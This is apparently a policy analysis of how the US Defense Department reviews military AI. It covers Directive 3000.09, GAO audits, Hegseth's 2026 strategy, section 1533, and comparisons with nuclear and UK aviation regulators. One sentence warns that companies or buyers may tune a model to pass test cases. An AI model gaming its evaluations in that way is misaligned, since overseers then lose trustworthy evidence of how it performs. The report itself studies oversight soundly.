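Suppose the Army buys two products built around the same vision model. One is a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them without human approval. The other is a program that finds vehicles in drone video and ranks them as targets for a staff officer to approve or reject. The drone would go through five checks.

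| Check | Who does it | Whom they answer to | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI tenets | The Army, with guidance from the CDAO | The Secretary of the Army; the CDAO answers to the under secretary for research and engineering | Internal policy, which the Pentagon's leaders can change |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The Secretary of Defense | The Deputy Secretary, for "urgent military need" |
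| Legal review | The Army, with the Pentagon's general counsel | The Secretaries of the Army and of Defense | No waiver in Directive 3000.09 |
| Testing | The Army; for the largest programmes, a testing office created by statute approves the plans for operational tests | The Secretaries of the Army and of Defense | No waiver in Directive 3000.09 |
| Monitoring after fielding | The Army | The Secretary of the Army | No waiver in Directive 3000.09 |

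The Pentagon calls its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". The effort is based on five ethical principles from February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life. A governable one can be switched off when it misbehaves. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary set out six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice, and in 2022 the Pentagon divided the work into 64 tasks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and agencies apply it to their own systems.

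The tenets cover both of the Army's products, but they are closer to guidance than to a licence. Officials told GAO that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". This makes some sense, since troops are unlikely to use software they don't trust, but it means the staff who assess AI are also supposed to help remove rules that slow its adoption.

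The senior review is much stricter. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires it for the drone because the drone is an autonomous weapon. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the drone. It needs approval again before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

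These officials have to verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drone must also keep to the time and area its operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. The officials also check, before the drone is fielded, that testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. A working group from across the Pentagon helps them, and its members must all be federal employees or on active military duty.

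The directive sets no limit on how often the drone may fail. It calls for "acceptable levels" of risk and explains that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Accepting some risk is reasonable for a weapon, but the directive leaves three officials to decide case by case how much is acceptable, much as the AEC's experts once did with reactors.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised defensive systems that protect bases, ships or drones by shooting at equipment rather than people. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines at all. Much as Dugway certified its own anthrax as dead, the service developing a weapon normally decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It can ask the working group for advice.

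In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, a statement Human Rights Watch (2023) cites in a critique of the policy. The services may have avoided building weapons that required the review, in which case it was perhaps a useful deterrent, or they may have designed and classified their weapons to fit the exemptions. The statement is too old to show how often the review happens now.

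Human Rights Watch counts the waiver for urgent military need among the directive's "significant loopholes". The U.S. Congress has since narrowed it a little by requiring the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reasons, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. The Pentagon therefore has to explain its decision to somebody outside the department, as a Secretary of Energy does when rejecting the Board's advice. A waiver lifts only the senior review, so the Army would still have to test the drone and review whether it is lawful.

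The testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning anything the weapon does that nobody designed it to do. Each time the software changes, they must confirm that its critical safety features still work. Once a weapon is fielded, the Army has to watch for changes that call for more testing. If the Army moved the drone from a desert to a snowy forest, or retrained it to hunt lorries, the change might be big enough to require a new senior review.

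### The program that only recommends

Most of these requirements would not apply to the Army's target-ranking program, because the directive covers only weapon systems. If the Army's lawyers decided the program was part of a weapon, the testing rules would apply. But the weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous, because an officer selects the targets, so it would not need the senior review.

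So three very senior officials would review the vision model if it were used in the drone, but perhaps none of them would if it were used in the ranking program. Yet the ranking program could do more damage, because it can send hundreds of other weapons to the places it recommends, while the drone can destroy only a few vehicles.

The exemption makes sense if the officer's approval is a real check. That depends on how much time the officer has, what evidence is available besides the program's own, and how often officers reject its suggestions. The directive requires operator-friendly displays and training for weapons, but it does not require anyone to measure these three factors for software that only gives advice.

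In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed text for the next defence authorisation bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The text would make the Pentagon extend its policy to AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on using force. It would also create a programme to report and fix AI incidents across the Pentagon.

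Memorandum 11's deadline for revising the directive passed in September, but no new version seems to have appeared. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicted that the revision might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones. Keeping a human in the loop would do little for target recommendation, which already has one.

### The January 2026 strategy

Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in a memo on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The memo calls for an "AI-first" military and starts seven fast-moving projects. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. The CDAO must track a wider set of AI efforts, rank them "by speed and impact", and report on them to the Pentagon's leaders every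 month.

The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring rules, but also testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. In a speech that month, he said the Pentagon was "blowing up these barriers", Air University reported.

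The Barrier Removal Board's waiver power is very broad, because most of the checks on the Army's drone are internal policy. The board cannot waive duties that Congress wrote into law, such as those of the testing office, but it could probably waive the responsible AI tenets. It is less clear whether the board could waive the senior review. Directive 3000.09 gives the decision to waive that review to the Deputy Secretary, but the memo makes no exception for the review. Congress might not hear about such a waiver from the board, since the notification law covers waivers issued under the directive. Unlike the rules for waivers at civilian agencies, the memo doesn't require the board to give reasons or publish anything about its decisions.

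The under secretary for research and engineering, who runs the Barrier Removal Board, also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and is one of the three officials who approve them for development. Since August 2025 the under secretary has also been in charge of the CDAO, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Public debate about the move was mostly about speed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the CDAO's predecessor, thought it signalled that AI was not a priority, while supporters thought it would get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. The more important effect for safety is that one official now promotes the technology, oversees much of its testing and can waive the rules.

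Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the military to get their latest models within 30 days of public release. This is now supposed to be a "primary procurement criterion".

Thirty days is enough to run a new model through existing automated tests, but probably not enough to set up proper operational testing and study the results. The directive would require tests of the change, and possibly a new senior review, if the Army put the new model in its drone, but it probably would not apply if the model went into the ranking program.

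### The case for moving fast

Hegseth mainly argues that military AI is a race in which the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means roughly how well a model does what its users intend. He also argues that models are improving too quickly for the military to rely on ones that are months or years old, and that troops should try new tools in the field and send back feedback within days.

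Testing a new model keeps the old one in use longer. If the new model makes half as many mistakes, every month of testing is a month of avoidable mistakes. But the Pentagon has to do some testing to know that the new model is better at the military task, not just at the tasks its maker advertises. A model that is better on average can also be worse in particular cases, and users may have learned to work around the old model's faults.

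Field feedback is also a useful form of monitoring. It works best for faults that users can see, such as a summary that leaves out half a report. An analyst who accepts a plausible but wrong identification of a building may never discover the error, and so would not report it.

The claim that speed outweighs alignment risk is harder to assess, because the memo doesn't estimate either risk. The claim also covers very different systems. Imperfect alignment in a program that drafts personnel reviews is mostly a nuisance and may well be worth accepting for speed, but the same reasoning is much less convincing for a drone that picks its own targets.

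The strategy also changes what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. Under that heading, Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Neither restriction has much to do with whether a system works reliably. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI, but also that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy put the same emphasis on adopting commercial models quickly. The memo did not repeal the 2020 principles or the tenets, but it required the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, which could mean small or large edits.

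### What the auditors found

The Pentagon's AI oversight was in some disarray before Hegseth's strategy. In November 2024 the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the CDAO was late in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI adoption strategy. The delays left other offices unsure what the CDAO was responsible for and caused confusion between it and the Pentagon's chief information officer.

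GAO's October 2026 report is the most detailed outside review of how the Pentagon applies its responsible AI policy. A Senate committee requested the report, which took GAO about two years. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one use of AI. These uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

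Several of the answers were worrying, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*:

- In four of the ten cases, officials told GAO that none of the system's requirements matched the responsible AI tenets.
- In three cases, they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use. In the other seven, they expected that someone would.
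- In four cases, their offices had not identified any operational risks.

The components did better on other questions. All ten had taken at least one step towards governing their chosen system, and nine had set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in their guidance.

GAO's ten cases were less than 3 percent of the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO warned that its results might not apply to the rest. The survey recorded what officials reported and did not test the software. A system whose requirements never mention the tenets may still have been tested carefully under ordinary engineering rules. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so it shows little about the strategy's effects.

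GAO's findings about the responsible AI programme don't depend on the survey. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, a figure that *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks the Pentagon had drawn up about four years earlier were unfinished.

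The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are supposed to discuss common problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The council dates from 2021 and was meant to have members at the level of colonel or the civilian equivalent, according to MeriTalk. CDAO officials blamed the gap on other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, and GAO thought it was "at risk of lapsing again", according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

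Two other complaints in the report are about whether AI can be checked. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous software runs. An Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models gave too little information about their data and algorithms.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, but the Board's experience with DOE showed that such agreement does not guarantee much. GAO had earlier recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out some of GAO's older recommendations on AI.

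### Section 1533

Congress has already ordered a more systematic review. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the yearly defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to write a standard way of assessing AI models and then use it on all its major AI systems. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The level of assessment should depend on how risky the use is. The law sets four deadlines:

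- **1 June 2026:** set up a team to write the framework.
- **1 January 2027:** choose the offices that will lead on each type of AI use.
- **1 June 2027:** finish the framework.
- **1 January 2028:** finish assessing the major systems.

By early December 2026, only the deadline for setting up the team had passed. The Secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. But the law does not require a public announcement, so outsiders may not learn how the work is going or how the assessments turn out.

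Section 1533 could fill part of the gap in Directive 3000.09, because it is not limited to weapons. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other Pentagon functions, and is tied to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with 100,000 users, should easily qualify. But a small unit's experimental targeting tool might not, however dangerous it is, because it could have fewer than 500 users.

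This is still self-regulation, because the head of the CDAO leads the team and all the members that the law names come from inside the Pentagon. They include information officers, AI chiefs and the services' heads of acquisition. The law does not name the statutory testing office as a member, although the Secretary can add it. The team's two legal aims are to evaluate AI models and to enable their "rapid development or procurement". Under the law, the Pentagon can also choose to use other federal agencies' assessments, which would bring in some outside expertise.

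Lawfare doubts that the framework will be as safety-oriented as the law's wording suggests, given Hegseth's instruction to treat risk as if the country were at war. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute like section 1533, but it might be able to waive the tests and thresholds that the team writes, since those will be Pentagon policy.

The 30-day aim for new models could also make assessments out of date. If the Pentagon assesses a system in late 2027 and replaces its model two months later, the assessment will describe a version no longer in use. The framework will need rules on what to retest after each change, like those Directive 3000.09 already has for weapons.

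### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

Officials have disclosed little about how the military used AI in Operation Epic Fury beyond the number of targets they say Maven helped strike. That number was at least 2,000 in the first four days, or about one every three minutes, day and night. Many people were working at once, and planners may have studied some targets for years, so this rate does not show how much human attention each target got. But even a low error rate could matter a lot at this scale. One uncaught wrong recommendation in every hundred would mean 130 mistakes among the full count of 13,000 targets.

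The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. The official totals omit how many recommendations were wrong, how many the operators rejected, and how many targets Maven found rather than merely displayed. "Helping" could mean anything from spotting a missile launcher to organizing a list. The totals therefore do not show whether Maven made any errors.

When a strike hits the wrong place while Maven is in use, the AI could be the cause, but so could an old database entry, a commander's decision or a missile that missed. To determine which, an investigator would need to see what the software recommended, what evidence the operator saw and what the operator changed. Until someone with access to those records publishes a finding, both the allegation that the software caused the error and the Pentagon's confidence in the software are unproven.

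### The conditions for failure

Nuclear self-regulation failed when several conditions held at once. Some clearly apply to the Pentagon's AI, while others apply only partly or are hard to judge from outside.

The clearest parallel with the nuclear weapons complex is pressure for output. The CDAO has to measure how quickly its main AI projects deploy, and Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use AI systems and how much those systems help the mission. The Responsible AI Division, which has three staff, works inside the same office. DOE's safety staff were in a similar position, although there were more of them.

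There is also no outside standard for how reliable military AI must be. International law limits what the military may attack, but the Pentagon wrote the tenets and Directive 3000.09 for itself and will also write the section 1533 framework. Congress has at least set a date for that framework and specified its contents, which is more direction than it gave the AEC in 1946.

Outsiders can see a little of how the Pentagon reviews its AI. GAO published answers from ten components, and the Pentagon tells Congress when it waives the senior review. But GAO did not test any of the systems, and nobody outside the Pentagon has a general right to read any AI incident reports it may keep. This condition mostly holds.

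AI companies often know more about their models than the officials who buy them, as the Air Force's complaint shows. The problem extends beyond the military. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that some federal officials had trouble getting technical experts to judge contractors' proposals. It is less clear that the companies have little to lose. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic within months, so it can punish a supplier quickly. But that dispute was about terms of use, and it is unknown whether the Pentagon would drop a popular model for being unsafe.

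It is also unclear whether leaders will leave before the results of their decisions are known. The office in charge of AI, counting its predecessor, has had three different bosses since 2018, so it may be hard to trace who was responsible for an old decision. But software can fail within weeks of release, while the official who approved it is still in the job.

The biggest difference from the nuclear plants is that military AI can quickly harm the Pentagon's own people. A faulty targeting tool can miss an enemy launcher or select friendly troops as a target, which gives commanders a reason to be careful, as submarine crews had. But the tool can also select a house full of foreign civilians, who have no way to report the fault to the Army's testers. The strike may count as a success until somebody inspects the site.

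## What carries over from nuclear plants to military AI

The people who forced the nuclear weapons complex to change mostly lived near it. A citizens' group in Spokane read Hanford's records, and the congressman for the district beside Rocky Flats tried to give the Board enforcement powers. Offenhauer notes that policymakers believed the public would keep supporting nuclear deterrence only if the plants became safer, so even defence hawks had a reason to satisfy "an alarmed public".

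Publicity was the Board's main source of influence, but it would be a weaker one for a reviewer of military AI, except when the victims are American troops. Foreign civilians whose homes are bombed by mistake have no member of Congress to represent them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, argue that Americans who dislike how the military uses AI should demand new laws, because neither the Pentagon nor an AI company will reliably act in the public's interest. Public demand works only for harms that Americans notice. A reviewer would therefore need a fixed duty to investigate strikes that go wrong, whether or not anyone at home complains, and a way to take reports from aid groups and foreign governments.

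### The likenesses

The Pentagon, like DOE, both runs the technology and judges it, and its leaders are pushing hard for output. Under the Department of War strategy of January 2026, military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Air University reported that Hegseth said barriers in areas such as testing now count as "operational risks", and that he promised a wartime approach to "people and policies" that block progress. Testers therefore have reason to worry that they will be seen as barriers if they ask for more time.

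Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think many of the old barriers deserved to be removed. But they complain that Memorandum 11 directs no funding to assurance, and that the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models. These gaps are a reason to have a reviewer with its own budget and staff, whom the CDAO cannot promote or dismiss.

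The rivalry with China resembles the one with the Soviet Union, and the January strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, finds that scholars mostly reject that label for AI as a whole but accept it for military uses. It is less clear that the first to field a model wins this race. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the advantage comes from how widely a military can use a technology, in which case a month of testing does less harm than the strategy implies. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects, even though it had a board to waive its rules.

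Safety work can backfire in a race. In one model that Hatz describes, investing in safety can increase the risk because it encourages people to deploy immature systems sooner. A reviewer should therefore state the conditions in which a system passed its tests, and not give it a general approval that a commander could take as permission to use it anywhere.

Secrecy hinders oversight of both nuclear plants and military AI, but physical evidence tells outsiders less about military AI. Independent scientists could find plutonium in the soil near Rocky Flats without anyone's permission. A crater shows where a missile landed, but not what led to the strike. A reviewer of military AI would depend almost completely on internal records, so somebody has to require the Pentagon to keep them. Unlike with nuclear weapons, outsiders can pay to test the commercial version of a model, although this reveals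 little about how it performs inside Maven on classified data.

Dependence on contractors is a worse problem for military AI than it was for nuclear plants. DOE owned its plants, so it could replace a bad contractor and keep the plant. The Pentagon rents its models, and Nguyen and Horowitz point out that the government "cannot replicate" the technology. The Pentagon can switch suppliers, and the January strategy tries to make that easier by requiring systems whose parts another company can replace. But a reviewer would still need contracts that give it the right to test the exact version in use, hear about changes in advance, and see fault reports from other customers.

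It would also need people who understand the models. The White House memorandum includes a plan for a reserve of AI experts from outside government. This might help, but many of them would have ties to the companies, much as most nuclear experts had ties to DOE when the Board was hiring.

### The differences

At its peak the weapons complex had about 16 major installations, by Offenhauer's count, and the Board could station staff at the most important ones. The January strategy aims to give three million people access to AI models. A reviewer could not inspect each person's use, so it would have to concentrate on the few models that most of the tools share.

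Software is easier to test than a reactor in one respect, because a tester can copy it and try to break the copy while the original stays in use. Nobody could build a spare Savannah River reactor to test what would happen if a foreman turned off the cooling water. But copies of software share their faults, so a bad update can affect every unit at once.

Nuclear inspectors could also measure radioactivity in units that mean the same thing at every site, such as the curie, whereas an AI system's error rate depends on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. Newer models may do much better, but with results this varied, no single limit could work for AI the way a dose limit works for radiation.

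Measuring a model's error rate on one well-defined task is fairly simple. Suppose a model wrongly identifies 1 percent of vehicles. The chance that it gets all of 300 independent test cases right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So 300 correct answers are good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent in conditions like those of the test. It is harder to collect 300 realistic cases with known answers and to decide whether 1 percent is acceptable. A new model has to repeat the whole test, but it can use the same cases.

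The Board started with a big advantage because it could borrow standards from commercial nuclear power. Civilian AI rules such as M-25-21 mostly prescribe procedures and rarely set numerical thresholds that a targeting tool could be tested against. A military AI reviewer could still borrow some standards, especially for aircraft maintenance software and other tools with a close civilian equivalent. For targeting, it would have to help write the standards before it could check compliance. That could be slow, since DOE took years just to plan an assessment of the standards it already had.

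### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Many experts dislike comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. AI also has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that governments can control, since even advanced chips get smuggled. And a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves.

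Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that private firms dominate AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. They also argue that peaceful and military nuclear work are fairly clearly separated, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium, whereas the same AI model could help design a medicine or a nerve agent. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the popular idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

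The comparison may also do harm. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with nuclear attack encourages "all-or-nothing thinking". According to Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), Anthropic and other companies spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and the US government then used the same logic against Anthropic. If AI is that powerful, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a private company does. Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government had never before applied to an American company.

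This last criticism is the most worrying for anyone who wants outside review. Congress let the AEC regulate itself in secret largely because atomic weapons seemed too important to treat like anything else. Officials could use the nuclear comparison to argue for treating AI the same way.

Most of the other criticisms concern a different proposal, to stop AI from spreading between countries. The scarcity of plutonium, for example, does not affect whether a department can judge its own work fairly. Hatz found that researchers often use the nuclear comparison in ways that do not require the technologies to be alike, for example as a warning about what not to do. The studies of domestic safety in her review draw mainly on industries with outside regulators, such as civilian nuclear power and aviation. The weapons complex is a closer match for military AI because it had no outside regulator.

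Even the hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work was partly a human invention. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where to draw the line, and that people settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. Thresholds for AI could develop in the same way, though it may take a long time.

Two cases outside the weapons plants are the best evidence that institutions matter more than physics. Naval Reactors used the same physics as Savannah River and also regulated itself, but had a far better record. Dugway, which worked with bacteria, repeated several of the weapons complex's mistakes. This is still only a handful of cases, and Hatz reports that other scholars worry about drawing lessons from a history that happened only once.

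The institutional argument is a good reason to have somebody outside the Pentagon check military AI, but not to copy the Board's procedures, which suit buildings that stand for decades.

### Seven launches before a plan

Suppose a board with the same deadlines had found a fault in Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, the day Anthropic launched it, and had sent the Secretary of War a draft recommendation the same day. A real board would take longer. The table assumes that everyone takes the full time allowed in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), without extensions, and that the board publishes its final version as soon as the comment period ends. The launches in the table come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

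| Day | Date | Step | Claude launches since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 May | Board sends its draft | Opus 4.8 |
| 30 | 27 June | Board publishes the recommendation | Fable 5 |
| 75 | 11 August | Secretary accepts it | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 |
| 165 | 9 November | Plan falls due | Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |

Anthropic made seven more launches before the Secretary's plan for dealing with the fault in Opus 4.8 was due on 9 November. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule, even the last of them, Haiku 5.5, should have reached the troops by 6 November. The Secretary would then have another year to carry out the plan.

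The example is hypothetical, since the Pentagon has fallen out with Anthropic. The count of seven also overstates the problem, because only two of the seven, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, were direct successors. A small, cheap model like Haiku would probably not replace Opus in a targeting system.

The number is the same for OpenAI, which does have a deal for the classified networks. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March. A draft recommendation sent that day would have required an answer by 19 May and a plan by 17 August. GPT-5.5 came out on 24 April, before the answer was due, and GPT-5.6 on 9 July, before the plan was due.

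Models also change between launches. Eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how it processed images and told customers they did not need to do anything. But in a tool that analyzes drone footage, even an improvement can change which objects the model detects, so somebody should rerun the tests. Memorandum 11 requires government approval for material modifications, but an official still has to decide which ones are material.

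The mismatch in pace is partly the Pentagon's choice. Microsoft once took 18 months to get GPT-4 onto the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The Board's full timetable, from draft to completed plan, takes 530 days, or about 17 and a half months, so it would have just fit within that delay. Few people would want to return to such delays, because troops would be using badly outdated models. But the Pentagon could deploy AI more slowly for targeting than for writing memos.

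### What can be slow and what must be fast

If a board takes five months to get a plan, its recommendations about a single version of a model would usually arrive too late. The board is best suited to issues that outlast any one model, such as how the Pentagon tests its models. A recommendation about testing would still be useful several versions later, and could save troops from a fault that each new model inherits from the last.

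An outside reviewer could approve test methods and passing thresholds at its own pace, and the Pentagon could then run the tests on each new version of a model before release. Collecting 300 realistic images of vehicles in dust, snow and camouflage might take a year, and so might agreeing on how many mistakes to accept, but running the finished test on a new model could take an afternoon. The reviewer should keep some of the test cases secret from both the companies and the office buying the model, because either may tune the model to pass them.

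Investigators can also take their time, provided that people preserve the evidence quickly. Software has a big advantage over a burnt building as evidence, because an investigator can give the same model the same inputs and see whether it makes the same mistake. That requires a saved copy of the version in use at the time of the incident. If the Pentagon has since replaced the model and kept neither the old version nor its records, the investigator may have little to examine.

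Checks on a particular version have to come before its release, and there is more time for them than the 30-day rule suggests. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before they give other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. If a developer released the model publicly on the thirtieth day, testers would have up to 60 days before the Pentagon's deadline. But sharing is voluntary, and giving the government early access does not give it to outside reviewers. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear comparison, but they too want governments to consider requiring risk assessments in secure facilities before companies deploy advanced commercial models.

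No check before release will catch everything. Kane and Chaudhry worry that officers will defer too readily to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates. The problem may appear only after months of use, when people are tired or have grown used to the tool. They also argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because troops work around systems they don't trust. The Pentagon would have to keep measuring how often officers reject the software's advice, and an outside reviewer could examine those figures every few months.

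Emergencies need a much faster route than the Board's, which has no deadline for the president's decision. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it, in what the newsletter codingwithroby described as a government suspension. Anthropic restored access 19 days later, on 1 July. A Secretary of Energy gets longer than that to comment on a draft recommendation from the Board.

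Switching off a targeting tool during a battle could get soldiers killed, so whoever orders the stop needs a replacement. The simplest precaution is to keep the last version that passed its tests ready to run.

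## Options for review inside a defence department

Somebody has to run those tests and keep the old versions, and defence departments' own staff could start soonest. They already have security clearances and access to the rooms where the software runs. It is hard, though, to keep them independent of the managers whose programmes they review. Britain tried to do this after an aircraft caught fire, and the United States after a series of weapons failed. How well it works depends mainly on who appoints and removes the head of the review team, what the reviewers can stop, what they can see, and whom they report to.

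### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, an old Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. According to the official summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, enemy forces cut short the search of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators had to work largely from photographs and recording equipment. The aircraft had just refuelled in flight, and the most likely cause of the fire was fuel leaking onto a hot air pipe.

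The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out why nobody had caught the danger beforehand. His report concentrated on the Nimrod's safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each hazard is, and shows what keeps the risk acceptable. A good safety case for the Nimrod would have identified that fuel could reach a hot pipe, and someone would then have had to deal with that hazard.

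BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as their independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, which was an assumption the safety case was supposed to test. The independent adviser did not help much because QinetiQ failed to challenge the work properly.

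Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that the armed forces had used safety cases only since 2002. The Haddon-Cave Review criticised a culture of "paper safety", in which people produced documents that did little to make anything safer. The review made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. These included making safety cases short, easy to understand and written by the people who would use them.

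### A regulator inside the ministry

Seven weeks after the Nimrod review came out, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, announced a new Military Aviation Authority (MAA), according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The MAA started work in 2010. It sets and enforces the safety rules for military flying, but does not buy, maintain or fly the aircraft. In 2015 the ministry made it part of a new Defence Safety Authority, along with accident investigators and regulators for other hazards, such as explosives and fire.

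The Defence Safety Authority can order a unit to fix a problem, restrict what it does or take the matter to ministers. Its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, describes how the MAA halted all crewed flying at one unit after finding problems with the safety of flying operations and with how some units checked their own work. The Board has never had comparable power over an American weapons plant.

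It is harder to tell whether the regulator has made the armed forces safer. Two service members died in confirmed safety-related accidents that year, slightly fewer than in each of the two years before, but the numbers are too small to show much. Particular cases are better evidence. A year earlier the authority had raised serious concerns about the Navy's submarines, and it now calls the Navy's response "first-class". The number of unfinished recommendations from accident investigations also fell, from 467 to 394.

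Other results were worse. The authority grades each defence organisation's safety as substantial, moderate, limited or unsatisfactory. It graded eight organisations, five as limited and three as moderate. It took 20 new enforcement actions and closed only 11, so the backlog grew from 35 to 44. One notice to the Navy, about its support ships, has been open since 2021. The committee of senior officials responsible for safety had shown "limited observable collective action" on the previous year's report. The Board used to make much the same criticism of DOE.

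The low grades count partly in the authority's favour, since a regulator that wanted to please the ministry would have given higher ones. The backlog of unresolved notices suggests that its power to halt activities works best when the people affected can fix the problem themselves. A squadron can improve its own checks to fly again, but many of the unresolved notices concern fuel and gas installations, where someone else has to fund the repairs.

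The authority's own inspections also do not yet cover the Army's tactical training on land, though it is now planning to extend them. This is a large gap because the authority found the clearest pattern of weak supervision and poor risk assessment in the Army's land training.

### Who checks British military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence has not set up an equivalent of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) for AI. Under its 2024 policy JSP 936, each part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 organisations have one, including the Army, the atomic weapons company AWE and the Defence Safety Authority.

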